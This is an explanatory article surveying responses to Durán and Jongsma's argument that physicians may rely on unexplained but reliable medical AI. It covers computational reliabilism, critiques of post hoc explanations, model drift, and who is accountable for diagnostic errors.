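# Responses to Durán and Jongsma's case against mandatory explainability in medical AI

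## What did Durán and Jongsma argue, and who responded?

Hospitals can use artificial intelligence (AI) to look for disease in medical images, prioritise patient files and recommend treatments. Some of these systems are black box algorithms, which means people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how the system gets from one to the other. Medical ethicists disagree about whether a physician may rely on such a system. Juan Manuel Durán, of Delft University of Technology, and Karin Jongsma, of University Medical Center Utrecht, addressed this question in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Journal of Medical Ethics, 2021). They argued that a physician can be justified in believing a result that nobody can explain, as long as there is good evidence that the system is reliable, but that a justified belief does not by itself justify treating a patient. Replies appeared within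 weeks, and a new critic responded as late as 2026.

### Black boxes in the clinic

A simple decision program follows rules that people wrote and can read, while a black box algorithm usually learns its behaviour from data. Developers train it on thousands of labelled examples, such as photographs of moles with their correct diagnoses, until it finds patterns that let it classify new photographs. They then measure its accuracy on a separate set of labelled examples. A physician can often check the algorithm's diagnosis but cannot explain how the algorithm reached it.

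*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* borrows Anders Søgaard's distinction between training opacity and inference opacity. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the training data produced the model's parameters, the numerical settings that determine its behaviour. Small changes in the data, even in the order of the examples, can alter the resulting model. Inference opacity, which is mostly the problem physicians face when treating a patient, means that experts cannot say why the model gives a certain output for a certain input.

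Many ethicists think the opacity of black boxes disqualifies them as standard medical practice. Physicians give and ask for reasons, and people hold them responsible partly based on those reasons. Durán and Jongsma's main opponent is Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes. On that view, medicine should not use black boxes at all.

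### The regress from A to P

Durán and Jongsma begin by distinguishing transparency from opacity. They use "transparency" to mean procedures that make an algorithm's inner workings interpretable to people. The usual tool is an interpretable predictor, a second algorithm that shows the variables and relations said to produce the black box's output. An algorithm is epistemically opaque when no person or group can survey the steps by which it reaches its output. Durán and Jongsma imagine someone halting an algorithm mid-run. Nobody could reconstruct its state before the halt, describe its state at the halt or predict what it would have done next, because human memory is too small and human calculation is too slow and error-prone.

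Some opacity arises because programmers routinely hide details that a task does not require. For example, the designer of a program that displays blood results need not know how the machine stores the haemoglobin value. Durán and Jongsma call this methodological opacity. They set aside opacity that comes from corporate secrecy or from users' lack of technical training, because neither concerns what people could know about the algorithm in principle.

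Durán and Jongsma's central argument against relying on transparency is that an algorithm used to explain a black box must itself be shown to be transparent. This second algorithm, the interpretable predictor, contains procedures that each describe relations among the black box's variables and functions and are supposed to entail its results. If the black box classifies skin cancers, the predictor might relate the size, shape and colour of a mole to labels such as "melanoma". The predictor's output, perhaps a heatmap or a decision tree, is not enough to make the black box intelligible, because the predictor may have formed misleading clusters or ignored variables that mattered. A supporter of transparency therefore has to show first that the predictor is transparent, and a third algorithm brought in for that purpose would need the same defence. In *Response to our reviewers*, their later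 answer to critics, Durán and Jongsma (2021) call this the algorithm regress.

Durán and Jongsma apply the same reasoning to audits, which the scholar Burrell had recommended as part of a remedy for opacity. Nobody can follow the code and operation of a complex AI system step by step. An auditor could examine a higher-level description of its functions, but would then need reasons to believe that description.

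The regress argument proves less than it first appears to. A heatmap cannot establish its own reliability, but that does not mean nobody could have good grounds for trusting one. A researcher could run an ordinary reliability test on P by altering the variables it picks out and checking whether A's output changes. Durán and Jongsma accept such tests for A and have no obvious reason to reject them for P.

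The regress also doesn't apply to Rudin's proposal, because a model that people can read directly needs no P. Durán and Jongsma answer Rudin with a separate and much shorter argument that building only interpretable algorithms might defeat the purpose of AI in medicine, which is to handle quantities of data that people cannot. They don't compare interpretable and opaque models to show how much accuracy medicine would lose.

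### Computational reliabilism

If inspecting an algorithm cannot justify belief in its results, the justification has to come from outside the algorithm. Durán and Jongsma find it in computational reliabilism (CR), which Durán and Formanek had developed for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2018). CR adapts process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it. For example, someone with good eyesight is justified in believing that there is a cup on the table, whether or not she knows how vision works. Philosophers call such theories externalist because what justifies a belief may be something the believer cannot inspect. Durán applies that label to CR in a later chapter, *Beyond Transparency*.

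The formal definition compares two probabilities. Take two systems whose results have been good so far. One is reliable, while the other is unreliable and got its results right by mere luck. According to CR, the next set of results is more likely to be trustworthy if it comes from the reliable system. Let T stand for "the next set of results is trustworthy", R for "a reliable process produced the first set" and L for "an unreliable process produced the first set by luck". Then:

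Pr(T | R) > Pr(T | L)

The inequality sets no threshold. If the lucky system has an even chance of being right next time, a rival with a 51 per cent chance satisfies the condition, and so does one with a 99 per cent chance. The informal version, on which a reliable algorithm gives trustworthy results "most of the time", is hardly more exact. The definition also assumes that one process is reliable and the other is not, without supplying a way to tell which is which. It does explain why reliability matters, since past success is a reason to expect more success only if something other than luck produced it. *From understanding to justifying*, a later application of CR to forensic evidence, acknowledges that the theory allows occasional errors, and even low predictive accuracy, provided the algorithm is reliable overall.

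Durán and Jongsma illustrate CR with an imaginary system, dose-AI, which calculates chemotherapy doses for different types of cancer. Because dose-AI is reliable, medical staff are justified in believing that a dose it recommends is right, without needing to know how it calculated the dose. If dose-AI and a rival system that was merely lucky had each recommended the right dose for twenty patients, their records would be identical, but only dose-AI's would give staff a reason to believe the twenty-first recommendation. Staff cannot tell from the twenty results which system is reliable, so they need further evidence about the process that produced them.

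Suppose dose-AI gets one dose in fifty wrong. A pharmacist who believes the wrong dose is exactly as justified as she was in believing the other forty-nine, because the same process produced it. Under CR, a justified belief can still be false. The inequality doesn't settle whether one error in fifty is tolerable for a toxic drug.

The further evidence comes from what the authors call reliability indicators. They take four from the work on simulations:

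- Verification and validation are checks on accuracy. Verification compares a program's solutions with known solutions, and validation compares its results with experimental data. For dose-AI, developers might first run cases with an agreed answer and then compare its doses with trial data.
- Robustness analysis asks whether a result reflects the core features of a model or is an artefact, for instance of a poor simplification. If a trivial change in how dose-AI represents body weight moved the dose sharply, staff would have reason to doubt it.
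- A history of implementations, successful and unsuccessful, draws on what engineers and scientists have learned from designing, coding and running such algorithms.
- Expert knowledge covers the judgements of specialists who evaluate a system and approve it.

Durán and Jongsma put most weight on expert knowledge because medicine depends heavily on experts and reliability varies from place to place. Their example is Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, whose reliability differed between the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. A local expert may notice such a difference. But expert approval is weakest as evidence when a black box finds patterns that experts cannot see, which is also when people most want to use one.

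Durán and Jongsma concede that some of the four indicators need adjusting and that others need to be added, because a simulation is arguably a different kind of algorithm from a medical AI system. Verification is one example. A program that solves equations can be tested on equations with known solutions, whereas a classifier trained on images can be checked only against the labels that people gave those images. They would add transparency to the list, and in one sentence they call it necessary, which critics emphasized. In their reply, Durán and Jongsma repeat that the list is open and that they have not ranked the indicators. CR as they leave it is therefore a framework for collecting evidence, with no rule for deciding when the evidence is enough or what to do when two indicators disagree.

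### From belief to treatment

Durán and Jongsma distinguish epistemic justification, having good enough reasons to believe something, from normative justification, having good enough moral reasons to act in a certain way. They hold that normative justification requires epistemic justification, so a physician is not morally justified in giving a treatment without reliable knowledge that it is likely to benefit the patient. But that knowledge alone is not enough to justify giving the treatment.

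Durán and Jongsma illustrate the gap with an algorithm that predicts late-onset sepsis, a dangerous and sometimes fatal infection, in babies born early. Suppose the algorithm predicts a raised risk and everyone accepts the prediction. Some physicians would give antibiotics at once, to be safe. Others would wait for the first symptoms, also to be safe, because the side effects of antibiotics are proportionate only if the baby develops the infection. Early treatment exposes some babies to those side effects unnecessarily, while waiting leaves some preventable infections untreated. The same data and the same principle of safety first support both courses.

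Other disagreements go beyond how to interpret one principle. Physicians and patients may start from different values, and people in medicine disagree about what counts as an illness and how much risk is acceptable. Durán and Jongsma conclude that people must deliberate about an algorithm's output and should not follow it blindly, however reliable it is.

The sepsis case illustrates the point well, partly because opacity plays no role in it. Even if the algorithm were fully transparent, the physicians could still disagree about the antibiotics. The example therefore supports the claim that belief is not enough for action, but it doesn't show whether an explanation would have helped the physicians decide. Durán and Jongsma argue separately that opacity need not stop people from holding physicians responsible or stop patients from choosing according to their own values.

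Durán and Jongsma also acknowledge that a reliable algorithm might still distort experts' decisions, or weaken a health system that hands decisions over to algorithms and neglects to train its staff. They place both dangers outside the scope of their article.

### The exchange from 2021 to 2026

The article appeared online on 18 March 2021, and the journal carried it in its May issue. Four commentaries came out that spring, and most of them granted a good part of the argument:

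- Mishra (2021), in *Transparent AI*, welcomed the reliabilist approach but complained that the authors conflate different types of opacity and so underrate some methods of transparency.
- Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, objected that an opaque system can conceal value judgements from doctor and patient, and that a system reliable today may not stay so.
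- Lang (2021), in *Concerning a seemingly intractable feature of the accountability gap*, accepted CR but doubted that anyone could prevent an error from recurring when nobody can investigate its cause.
- Grote (2021), in *Trustworthy medical AI systems need to know when they don’t know*, kept to the question of belief and pressed for uncertainty quantification, methods by which a system reports how unsure it is of a particular output.

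*Triage, consent and trusting black boxes* (Boyd, 2021) is the editorial introducing the May issue, which opens with the ethics of triage in the coronavirus pandemic. The editorial does not rebut Durán and Jongsma.

In a one-page reply published online on 14 June 2021, Durán and Jongsma defended computational reliabilism (CR) as a genuine alternative to transparency. They blamed some of the resistance to CR on a habit of thinking in terms of transparency, and accepted Grote's uncertainty quantification as a possible further indicator of reliability.

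Also in 2021, Ferrario found in *Design publicity of black box algorithms* that CR still lacked indicators made for black boxes. Ferrario proposed to supply them through design publicity, which means disclosing a system's goals, how its makers built those goals into it, and how well it meets them.

The journal published another, much more hostile piece on the dispute in May 2026. *Response: On misconceptions in the ethical assessment of medical AI* accuses Durán and Jongsma of confusing distinct technical concepts and ignoring the methods that biostatistics, epidemiology and economics already have for handling uncertainty and establishing causes.

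## Is evidence of reliability enough to trust an unexplained result?

Durán and Jongsma make conflicting claims about transparency in their 2021 article. In the abstract, they write that computational reliabilism (CR) "does not require transparency" and still justifies belief in a system's results. Later, as Véliz and colleagues pointed out, Durán and Jongsma call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black box is reliable. If transparency is necessary, evidence of reliability can't justify belief in the results of a fully opaque system, and the article's main conclusion fails.

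In their reply, Durán and Jongsma neither mention nor withdraw the troublesome sentence. They write that CR does not require anyone to "open" the algorithm, which shows which of the two statements they would keep. The contradiction stands because the article defines transparency in terms of an algorithm's inner workings. A weaker definition might reconcile the statements, since CR does need openness about test results and training data so that people can check a developer's reliability indicators.

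Durán's later chapter on computational reliabilism (CR), which appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in a book in 2026, no longer makes explanation a condition of any kind for justified belief in an algorithm's output. Durán sets out two rival definitions of justification. On the transparency view, a person is justified in believing an output if someone shows her, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm arrived at it and she has reasons to accept that account. Under CR, she is justified if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated the output.

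One of Durán's own examples makes the two views harder to separate. Researchers used BenevolentAI, a search system, to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Durán first presents the system's knowledge graph, a map of relations among drugs, genes and diseases, as a way to make the system transparent. Later he counts the same graph as evidence of reliability, and holds that a version without such built-in knowledge would be harder to justify. Applied this way, CR requires some knowledge of a system's design, though not an explanation of each result, such as how the system came to rank baricitinib above other drugs.

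### Which opacity do explanations fail to remove?

Mishra's objection begins with the meaning of "opacity". Machine-learning researchers usually attribute opacity to a mismatch between trained models, which work across a huge number of dimensions, and people, who reason on a small scale and look for meaning. Mishra argues that if Durán and Jongsma have this mismatch in mind, it is unclear why they think transparency methods cannot overcome it. A method that condenses thousands of variables into a few that a physician recognises would seem to address exactly this problem.

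Durán and Jongsma's argument better fits the problem in their example of the halted algorithm, where nobody can reconstruct the computation step by step. A dermatologist rarely wants to do that. She may want to know whether the system responded to the mole or to a ruler next to it in the photograph, and she could learn that from a rough summary even if no human could follow the full computation.

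*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of opacity, following the philosopher Kathleen Creel. Functional opacity means not knowing how a model works as a whole, structural opacity means not knowing how the code implements the model, and run opacity means not knowing how the model produced a particular result. A heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output, may reduce run opacity for one scan but do little to reduce functional opacity.

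Durán and Jongsma's reply does not name Mishra. Neither their complaint that critics are too attached to transparency nor the regress argument shows which opacity a given method fails to remove. The complaint also doesn't fit Mishra, who argues in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, a thesis on deep learning in clinical care, that explanations are not necessary to deal with the ethical and epistemic problems that black boxes raise. Mishra accepts that medicine can use opaque systems but still thinks Durán and Jongsma undervalue some of the tools for understanding them.

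The case against those tools rests partly on an experiment by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, which Grote describes. They compared heatmaps for a trained network with heatmaps for an untrained one whose settings were random, and also compared heatmaps for networks trained on correct labels and on shuffled labels. The heatmaps often barely differed. A heatmap that looks the same whether or not the network has learned anything is poor evidence of what it has learned. Cynthia Rudin also argues from principle that every post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation completely faithful to the black box would be the black box itself.

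*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, by Joshua Hatherley, Lauritz Munch and Jens Christian Bjerring, accepts that such explanations only approximate a system's workings but argues that they can still help. It cites a study by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Radiologists who saw heatmaps along with the system's predictions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the predictions alone. They were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In another study, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed.

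Hatherley and colleagues also report negative results, including cases where people and AI together performed worse with explanations than without them. The 4.7-point gain is therefore evidence only for one kind of heatmap on one task. But Senoner and colleagues' argument matters for CR because it is in effect a reliabilist defence of explanations. They measured whether diagnoses improved, and did not need to show that the heatmaps were faithful or find another algorithm to explain them. A heatmap that passes such a test could be added to Durán and Jongsma's list of indicators.

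### Knowing when a system is unsure

A physician cannot tell from a system's good overall record which of its results to doubt. A system that is right about 95 per cent of scans might give a confidence of 99 per cent for one patient's diagnosis and 60 per cent for the next. The record supports both results equally, but the second patient probably needs another test.

Grote's commentary, *Trustworthy medical AI systems need to know when they don't know*, calls for systems that can indicate when their outputs are uncertain. Durán and Jongsma accepted uncertainty quantification as an indicator of reliability, but agreed with Grote that it cannot establish trust on its own. Grote adds in his 2023 paper that good trial results and test scores across many patients may not show whether a system is reliable for a particular patient.

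The concession weakens CR only slightly. A reported confidence of 60 per cent could also be wrong, but developers can test it without explaining how the system produced it. They gather the cases in which the system reported 60 per cent and check whether roughly 60 per cent of those results were correct. This test is weakest for patients unlike those in the test data, and these patients would benefit most from a warning.

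Some researchers now want medical AI to give clinicians more than a number. *Integrating Explainability and Uncertainty Estimation in Medical AI* (2025), a position paper, argues for combining research on explainability and uncertainty estimation, which have developed separately, so that systems express their uncertainty in a form clinicians can interpret. In March 2026 MIT News described a framework for systems that detect when their confidence exceeds what the evidence supports and could then request a particular test or recommend a specialist. A physician can act on a request for a missing blood test without knowing how the network processes blood tests.

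### The closed factory

A reliable system can also become unreliable. Véliz and colleagues imagine a black box that judges how severe a patient's cancer is. Some patients live in a postcode with a toxic factory, and whenever their scans are ambiguous, the system correctly diagnoses a serious cancer. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the system still treats the postcode as a sign of danger, so patients have unnecessary operations.

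A hospital could easily miss this. Suppose the system reads 10,000 scans, including 100 from the affected postcode, and calls all 100 severe. Before the closure 80 of those calls are right, and afterwards only 20 are. If the system is right about 95 per cent of the other scans throughout, its overall accuracy falls only from 94.85 to 94.25 per cent.

| | Before closure | After closure |
|---|---|---|
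| Correct results, affected postcode (100 scans) | 80 | 20 |
| Correct results elsewhere (9,900 scans) | 9,405 | 9,405 |
| Overall accuracy | 94.85% | 94.25% |

Accuracy in the postcode falls from 80 to 20 per cent, but overall accuracy falls by only 0.6 of a percentage point, which a hospital could easily put down to chance. In his chapter, Durán calls errors like these "statistically insignificant but serious", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. They are a problem for any theory that defines a reliable system as one that is right most of the time.

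The hospital might not know that the 80 calls were wrong. When a surgeon removes a tumour, nobody can observe what it would have done if left alone. A patient who stays healthy may or may not have needed the operation, and both cases look like successes in the records. Véliz and colleagues conclude that CR's indicators cannot reveal the overtreatment and that only randomised controlled trials can. Such a trial randomly assigns some patients to receive the treatment the algorithm favours. If the others do just as well, the treatment was unnecessary.

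They are right that a comparison group provides information that a record of past diagnoses lacks, but "only" is too strong for at least part of the problem. If pathologists examined the removed tumours and found that most were not severe, counting the postcode's cases separately would reveal the misdiagnoses without a trial. A trial can also miss them. One that finished before the factory closed would have led to the system's approval, and one that ran afterwards but reported only an average over all 10,000 patients could hide the results for the 100 relevant patients.

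The system would go out of date even if it were transparent. A printed rule, "if the scan is doubtful and the patient lives in this postcode, assume severe cancer", would fail on the same day. But a physician who heard about the closure could read the printed rule and cross it out, whereas with a black box she may not know that the postcode plays any part. The case is therefore an objection to every ageing model, and opacity makes the problem worse by delaying the repair. Grote reaches a similar view of generalisation, a model's ability to perform well outside its training conditions. On this view, opacity makes auditing harder, but transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation.

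Durán and Jongsma's reply does not address the factory example, but in his chapter Durán grants that a system may be reliable only locally, that claims about reliability don't hold forever, and that a system whose failures persist becomes unreliable. He also holds that reliability is a propensity to give true results over an appropriate range of cases, not just a track record. On that view, the system became unreliable for the postcode when the risk disappeared, even though its record still looked excellent. This is correct, but the staff would learn of the failure only if someone were monitoring the right group of patients.

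Véliz and colleagues urge caution about the common comparison between unexplained algorithms and aspirin, which doctors used long before anyone understood how it worked. The way aspirin works doesn't change, whereas many algorithms change as they take in new data. Developers also decide how an algorithm works.

### Validation, correlation and cause

*On misconceptions in the ethical assessment of medical AI* (May 2026) criticizes Durán and Jongsma for neglecting statistical methods, treating AI and machine learning as one uniform thing, and equating unexplained correlations with epistemic opacity. It recommends rigorous validation, transparent performance metrics, and suitable frameworks for causal inference and accountability.

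The charge about correlations doesn't fit Durán and Jongsma's definition of opacity, which concerns whether people can survey an algorithm's steps. A simple regression isn't opaque, because a statistician can follow every step, but the statistician may still not know why two variables are correlated. The call for validation is hardly an objection, since validation is one of computational reliabilism's original indicators of reliability.

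The response adds most on causal inference. Durán himself discusses a well-known neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients were at risk. It rated patients with asthma as low risk, which matched the data because hospitals treated them more intensively. A hospital that gave them less care because of the rating would remove the treatment that kept them safe. The prediction was accurate, but doctors in triage need to know how a patient would fare without special treatment. Finding this problem required asking what caused the low death rate, since checking more predictions against more records of the same kind would not have revealed it.

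### Rebuilding the reliability case

The alternatives to CR also have difficulties. Grote (2023) compares three responses to opacity: post hoc explanation, reliabilism, and models that are interpretable by design. He judges them by whether they help developers establish that a model will work in new settings and help clinicians make good decisions with it.

He thinks heatmaps show clinicians where to look without identifying what they should see there. One of the two versions of reliabilism, which Alex John London put forward in 2019, would have medicine evaluate AI as it evaluates drugs, preferably with randomised trials, and tolerate opacity in both. Grote objects that results are less likely to hold in new settings for AI than for drugs. A drug's effect often carries over from a trial to ordinary practice if the trial included the relevant groups of patients, but a model can fail at another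 hospital in the same city. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during training but could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

Grote thinks CR's indicators address the right issues but calls the theory too vague to guide anyone, because nobody had worked out what each indicator requires of a medical model or what baseline of accuracy and robustness a model should meet. He describes CR as "a promising research program, rather than a full-fledged theory", and prefers interpretability by design. He doubts that very simple models are feasible for much of medicine, so he favours hybrids, such as a network for reading mammograms that builds in the way radiologists reason from earlier cases. But he also reports that people struggle to spot errors even in quite simple interpretable models because they have too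 much information to take in.

Durán's chapter goes some way towards filling the gap. He now sorts indicators into three types:

- Technical performance includes accuracy, error rates, the handling of data and the choice of model architecture.
- Computer-based scientific practice covers expert knowledge and how well the system connects with established theories and concepts.
- The social construction of reliability is the process by which a scientific community debates, replicates and accepts or rejects the results.

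He also moves from reliable "algorithms", the word in Durán's preprint, to reliable "algorithmic systems", which include the people and practices around the code.

Durán's main example relies on the second type. It concerns a network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". The network scored 0.954 on the standard measure AUC. Durán reads this as roughly 95 per cent of faces classified correctly, but AUC measures how often a system scores a random positive case above a random negative one. This error doesn't damage his argument, because the network's categories had no basis in criminology, psychology or law. However well it separated the photographs, nobody was justified in believing that a person was a criminal because of its output. CR can therefore reject a system that performs well on its own test, which answers the suspicion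 that it would approve any algorithm with a high score.

Durán still gives neither the thresholds that Grote asked for nor a rule for weighing indicators against each other, and says that their relative importance depends on the context.

Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, start from London's comparison with drugs and develop a separate version of reliabilism, limited to machine learning. They model it on clinical translation, the process that turns a molecule into a treatment. To treat patients with a molecule, doctors need to know the dose, the timing, which patients it suits and what outcome to expect. Researchers call this information an intervention ensemble. Ratti and Zuchowski propose a similar "learning ensemble" for AI, which would document a system's purpose, the conditions under which developers built and tested it, and how well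 it performed and by which measures.

They separate two claims that CR tends to treat as one. Ensemble-reliability means that a system consistently gives adequate results in its original setting, and use-reliability means that it does so in a new one. The documentation matters for both. In 2020 Poore and colleagues reported that a system could detect cancer from traces of microbial DNA with 95 to 100 per cent accuracy. Gihawi and colleagues showed in 2023 that much of the supposed microbial DNA was probably human, partly because the reference databases contained mislabelled human sequences. Some of the microbes had never been found in people. Nothing in the accuracy figures revealed these problems, but information about where the data came from could have.

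Ratti and Zuchowski call transparency "redundant" because doctors can manage the risks of opacity without removing it. Yet their list of useful components includes explanation tools, which can show that a system is relying on irrelevant parts of an image. The two statements are compatible if explanations are one useful test among several. That position is more careful than the sentence Véliz and colleagues pointed out in 2021. Whether a hospital can do without that test depends on the fault it needs to find. Ratti and Zuchowski recommend reporting accuracy separately for groups such as demographic categories, disease subtypes and levels of severity, but these groups may not match the postcode around the closed factory. If an explanation tool showed how heavily the system relied on postcodes, staff would at least know to check them when the neighbourhood changed.

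## Who is accountable when an unexplained result is wrong?

A system with strong evidence of reliability will still be wrong about some patients. In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) imagine a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI system, which has a better record than he does, reports with high confidence that the tumour is benign. He has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies after the delay in treatment. Without the system, the radiologist would have followed his own judgement.

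Many ethicists see a responsibility gap here, meaning a harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004. People are usually responsible only for what they could foresee and control, and Matthias argued that nobody can adequately predict or control a machine that keeps learning as it works. An opaque system that stopped learning before the hospital bought it raises a similar problem, because the radiologist knew that the system made mistakes but could not tell that this was one of them.

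### The comparison with MRI scanners

Durán and Jongsma deny that opacity excuses the physician. Physicians already use MRI scanners without fully understanding them, and they have enough control over them to answer for mistakes, including those the scanner causes. Durán and Jongsma think the same can be true of medical AI. They also cite John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that people hold AI to a double standard. Nobody can inspect how a colleague reached a decision, and people generally accept an explanation given afterwards.

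Medical training gives the comparison some support. Sand, Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Responsibility beyond design*, examine a list of ten professional activities that trainee radiologists must master. The list does not require them to explain how an MRI scanner produces an image, although critics often demand this kind of knowledge about AI.

A scanner produces an image for the radiologist to interpret, whereas a diagnostic system supplies the interpretation. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, likewise observe that machine learning often functions as a second opinion, unlike tools that merely supplement care. A radiologist may recognise a distorted image, but cannot tell from the word "benign" alone whether it is right. Engineers also understand how scanners work, so a hospital can ask an engineer to trace a fault. When a black-box system fails, even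 its developers may not know why.

Physicians' willingness to accept responsibility doesn't settle whether it is fair to hold them responsible. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, physicians said that responsibility remained with them, even though they controlled neither the design nor the workings of AI systems. One physician wanted developers to share the responsibility but thought this unlikely. The patients wanted someone identifiable to answer for decisions, and one said, "There has to be a physician behind it."

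### Preventing the next mistake

In his 2021 commentary, Lang accepts the MRI comparison and adds that physicians are somewhat opaque even to themselves. But he objects that finding someone to blame does not prevent the next mistake. Hospitals reduce errors by investigating what made an error likely and changing it, and with a black box the investigation may not find the cause. Lang asks whether everyone must simply accept that a system with 97 per cent accuracy will fail the other 3 per cent of patients. Developers can retrain the system on its mistakes, but it may repeat a mistake many times before it improves, and it may never improve enough. Lang thinks that failing to prevent repeated mistakes also wrongs past victims, because part of making amends is assuring them that others will not suffer the same harm.

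This is a good objection to the MRI comparison, but hospitals can prevent some errors without explaining them. Lang and colleagues later describe a New York hospital that in 2012 mistakenly discharged a 12-year-old boy, who died of sepsis soon afterwards. The hospital changed its discharge policy and required additional checklists. Similarly, the radiologist's hospital could require a biopsy whenever the physician or the system suspects cancer. That rule might have saved the patient, and staff could apply it without understanding the network. But it would also lead to unnecessary biopsies for other patients. To design a narrower rule, the hospital would need to know what kind of tumour misled the system.

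In their reply, Durán and Jongsma distinguish answering for past harm from forward-looking responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. They say physicians should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and understand the input data and its quality. They say Lang seems to suggest this too, but they don't explain how anyone would find the cause of a black box's error.

Sand and colleagues develop the idea into six duties for physicians who use AI to read medical images:

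- Tell patients how uncertain the result is, including how far accuracy in experiments may carry over to the clinic.
- Know the range of reasonable outputs. In a deliberately exaggerated example, a physician should doubt a system that diagnoses prostate cancer from a brain scan.
- Understand what data the system uses and how good the data is.
- Watch for a decline in one's own skill, and keep practising reading images even if the system is reliable.
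- Remember that the system performs a narrow task. If it finds no sign of one cancer, the patient may still have another.
- Monitor the system's accuracy over time, since a software update or a hacker could reduce it.

These duties would prevent some harm, but they wouldn't have helped the radiologist much. "Benign" was a reasonable output, and he still had enough skill to suspect cancer. Sand and colleagues accept that a system may detect things no human can see, and in those cases a physician has little evidence except its record. The duty to monitor accuracy is also hard for one physician to fulfil. A radiologist who sees a few of a system's errors each month can't easily tell whether it is getting worse, so the hospital would have to collect results from all its staff.

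### Taking responsibility without blame

Lang and colleagues argue that the radiologist is not to blame for the misdiagnosis, but that someone should still take responsibility for it. Some people deny that this leaves a gap in responsibility, arguing that nobody did wrong if the system met an accepted standard, much as regulators tolerate a small share of defective surgical gloves. Lang and colleagues reply that this assumes the standard is morally good enough, which is the point in dispute. Others deny it by tracing responsibility to whoever chose to use the system. Lang and colleagues reply that many people contribute to such an outcome, and that the radiologist was weighing his own judgement against a more accurate source. They find it odd that he should carry all the responsibility if working with the system is a collaboration.

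They use "responsibility gap" more broadly than Matthias, to include duties that opacity may prevent people from fulfilling. They identify four such duties and divide them between the system's makers and its users.

| Duty | Who should take it on |
|---|---|
| Anticipate where the system will fail | Developers and their companies |
| Explain a result to patients and families | Clinicians and hospitals |
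| Answer for harm already done | Clinicians and hospitals |
| Prevent the same error from recurring | Developers and their companies |

Under Lang and colleagues' proposal, the radiologist would apologize to the patient and explain that he had relied on technology that rarely makes mistakes, and that doing so had caused grave harm. The hospital might help with the patient's losses, and the developers would keep studying the system's errors. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that an apology could invite a lawsuit, but they expect a more accurate system to reduce errors, and therefore liability, overall.

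Lang and colleagues' moral argument uses Shlomo Cohen's idea of forced supererogation. Supererogatory acts are good acts beyond what duty requires. Cohen argues that sometimes the only alternative to such an act is wrong, though not blameworthy. Lang and colleagues think refusing to take responsibility for a black box's errors is wrong in this way. The developers and the hospital knew, or should have known, that the system would make errors nobody could explain, and they chose to build or use it.

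The proposal deals better with apology and compensation than with prevention, because a company can accept responsibility for correcting an error without learning what caused it. Lang and colleagues ask developers to improve their systems "even if incrementally", which leaves Lang's original objection largely unanswered. Their proposal also depends on companies volunteering to take responsibility. A company that declines has done something wrong, but by their own account nobody can blame it. They leave open how law or policy might require more.

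Theunissen and Browning want the institutions that design and deploy a system to provide a different kind of explanation, which they call an institutional explanation. It gives medical staff reasons to rely on the system by describing its purpose, the clinicians' part in its design, the measures of its accuracy and the procedures for auditing it. For a system that detects melanoma, the explanation would include the fact that developers trained the system mainly on light-skinned people, so it is probably less reliable on darker skin. Theunissen and Browning regard computational reliabilism (CR) as essential, but think it focuses on how engineers design and test systems in the lab.

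Their example is again the detection of diabetic eye disease. Google's system often failed on the poorly lit or off-centre images that clinics took, and it burdened the nurses who had to use it. An institutional explanation could help assign blame in such a case. If a company knew that its system needed well-lit images and sold it to a badly lit clinic without a warning, people could hold the company responsible without knowing how the network worked. Such an explanation would not help with the radiologist's case if the company had disclosed everything it knew and the hospital had tested the system properly.

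### Does a more accurate system lead to better decisions?

The radiologist deferred after comparing his record with the system's, but other physicians may defer because they have stopped checking. Véliz and colleagues warn of automation complacency, the tendency to overestimate how reliable a decision aid is. They wonder whether transparency would offer some protection, since people could hold a clinician more accountable if she could retrace a recommendation. They treat the effect of black boxes on complacency as an open empirical question.

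In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) argues that defenders of opaque AI often overlook how people use it. He says that if results are what matter, they should care about the accuracy of the final decision, which depends on both the system and the person.

Buijsman describes a study by Schemmer and colleagues in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They made a decision, saw the output of an AI system that was 86 per cent accurate, and could then change their minds. The researchers paid them extra for each correct answer. Buijsman reports that people were right 55.5 per cent of the time without the AI and 53.9 per cent with it, and that they kept their original answer 72 per cent of the time when the AI disagreed with them.

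These figures are hard to reconcile. If people who were right 55.5 per cent of the time switched to the AI's answer in a random 28 per cent of disagreements, their accuracy should rise by 28 per cent of the 30.5-point gap between them and the AI, to about 64 per cent. For accuracy to fall, they would have had to switch mainly when the AI was wrong, or the people who used the AI would have had to be worse at the task already. The study is better evidence that people ignore good advice than that the advice made their decisions worse.

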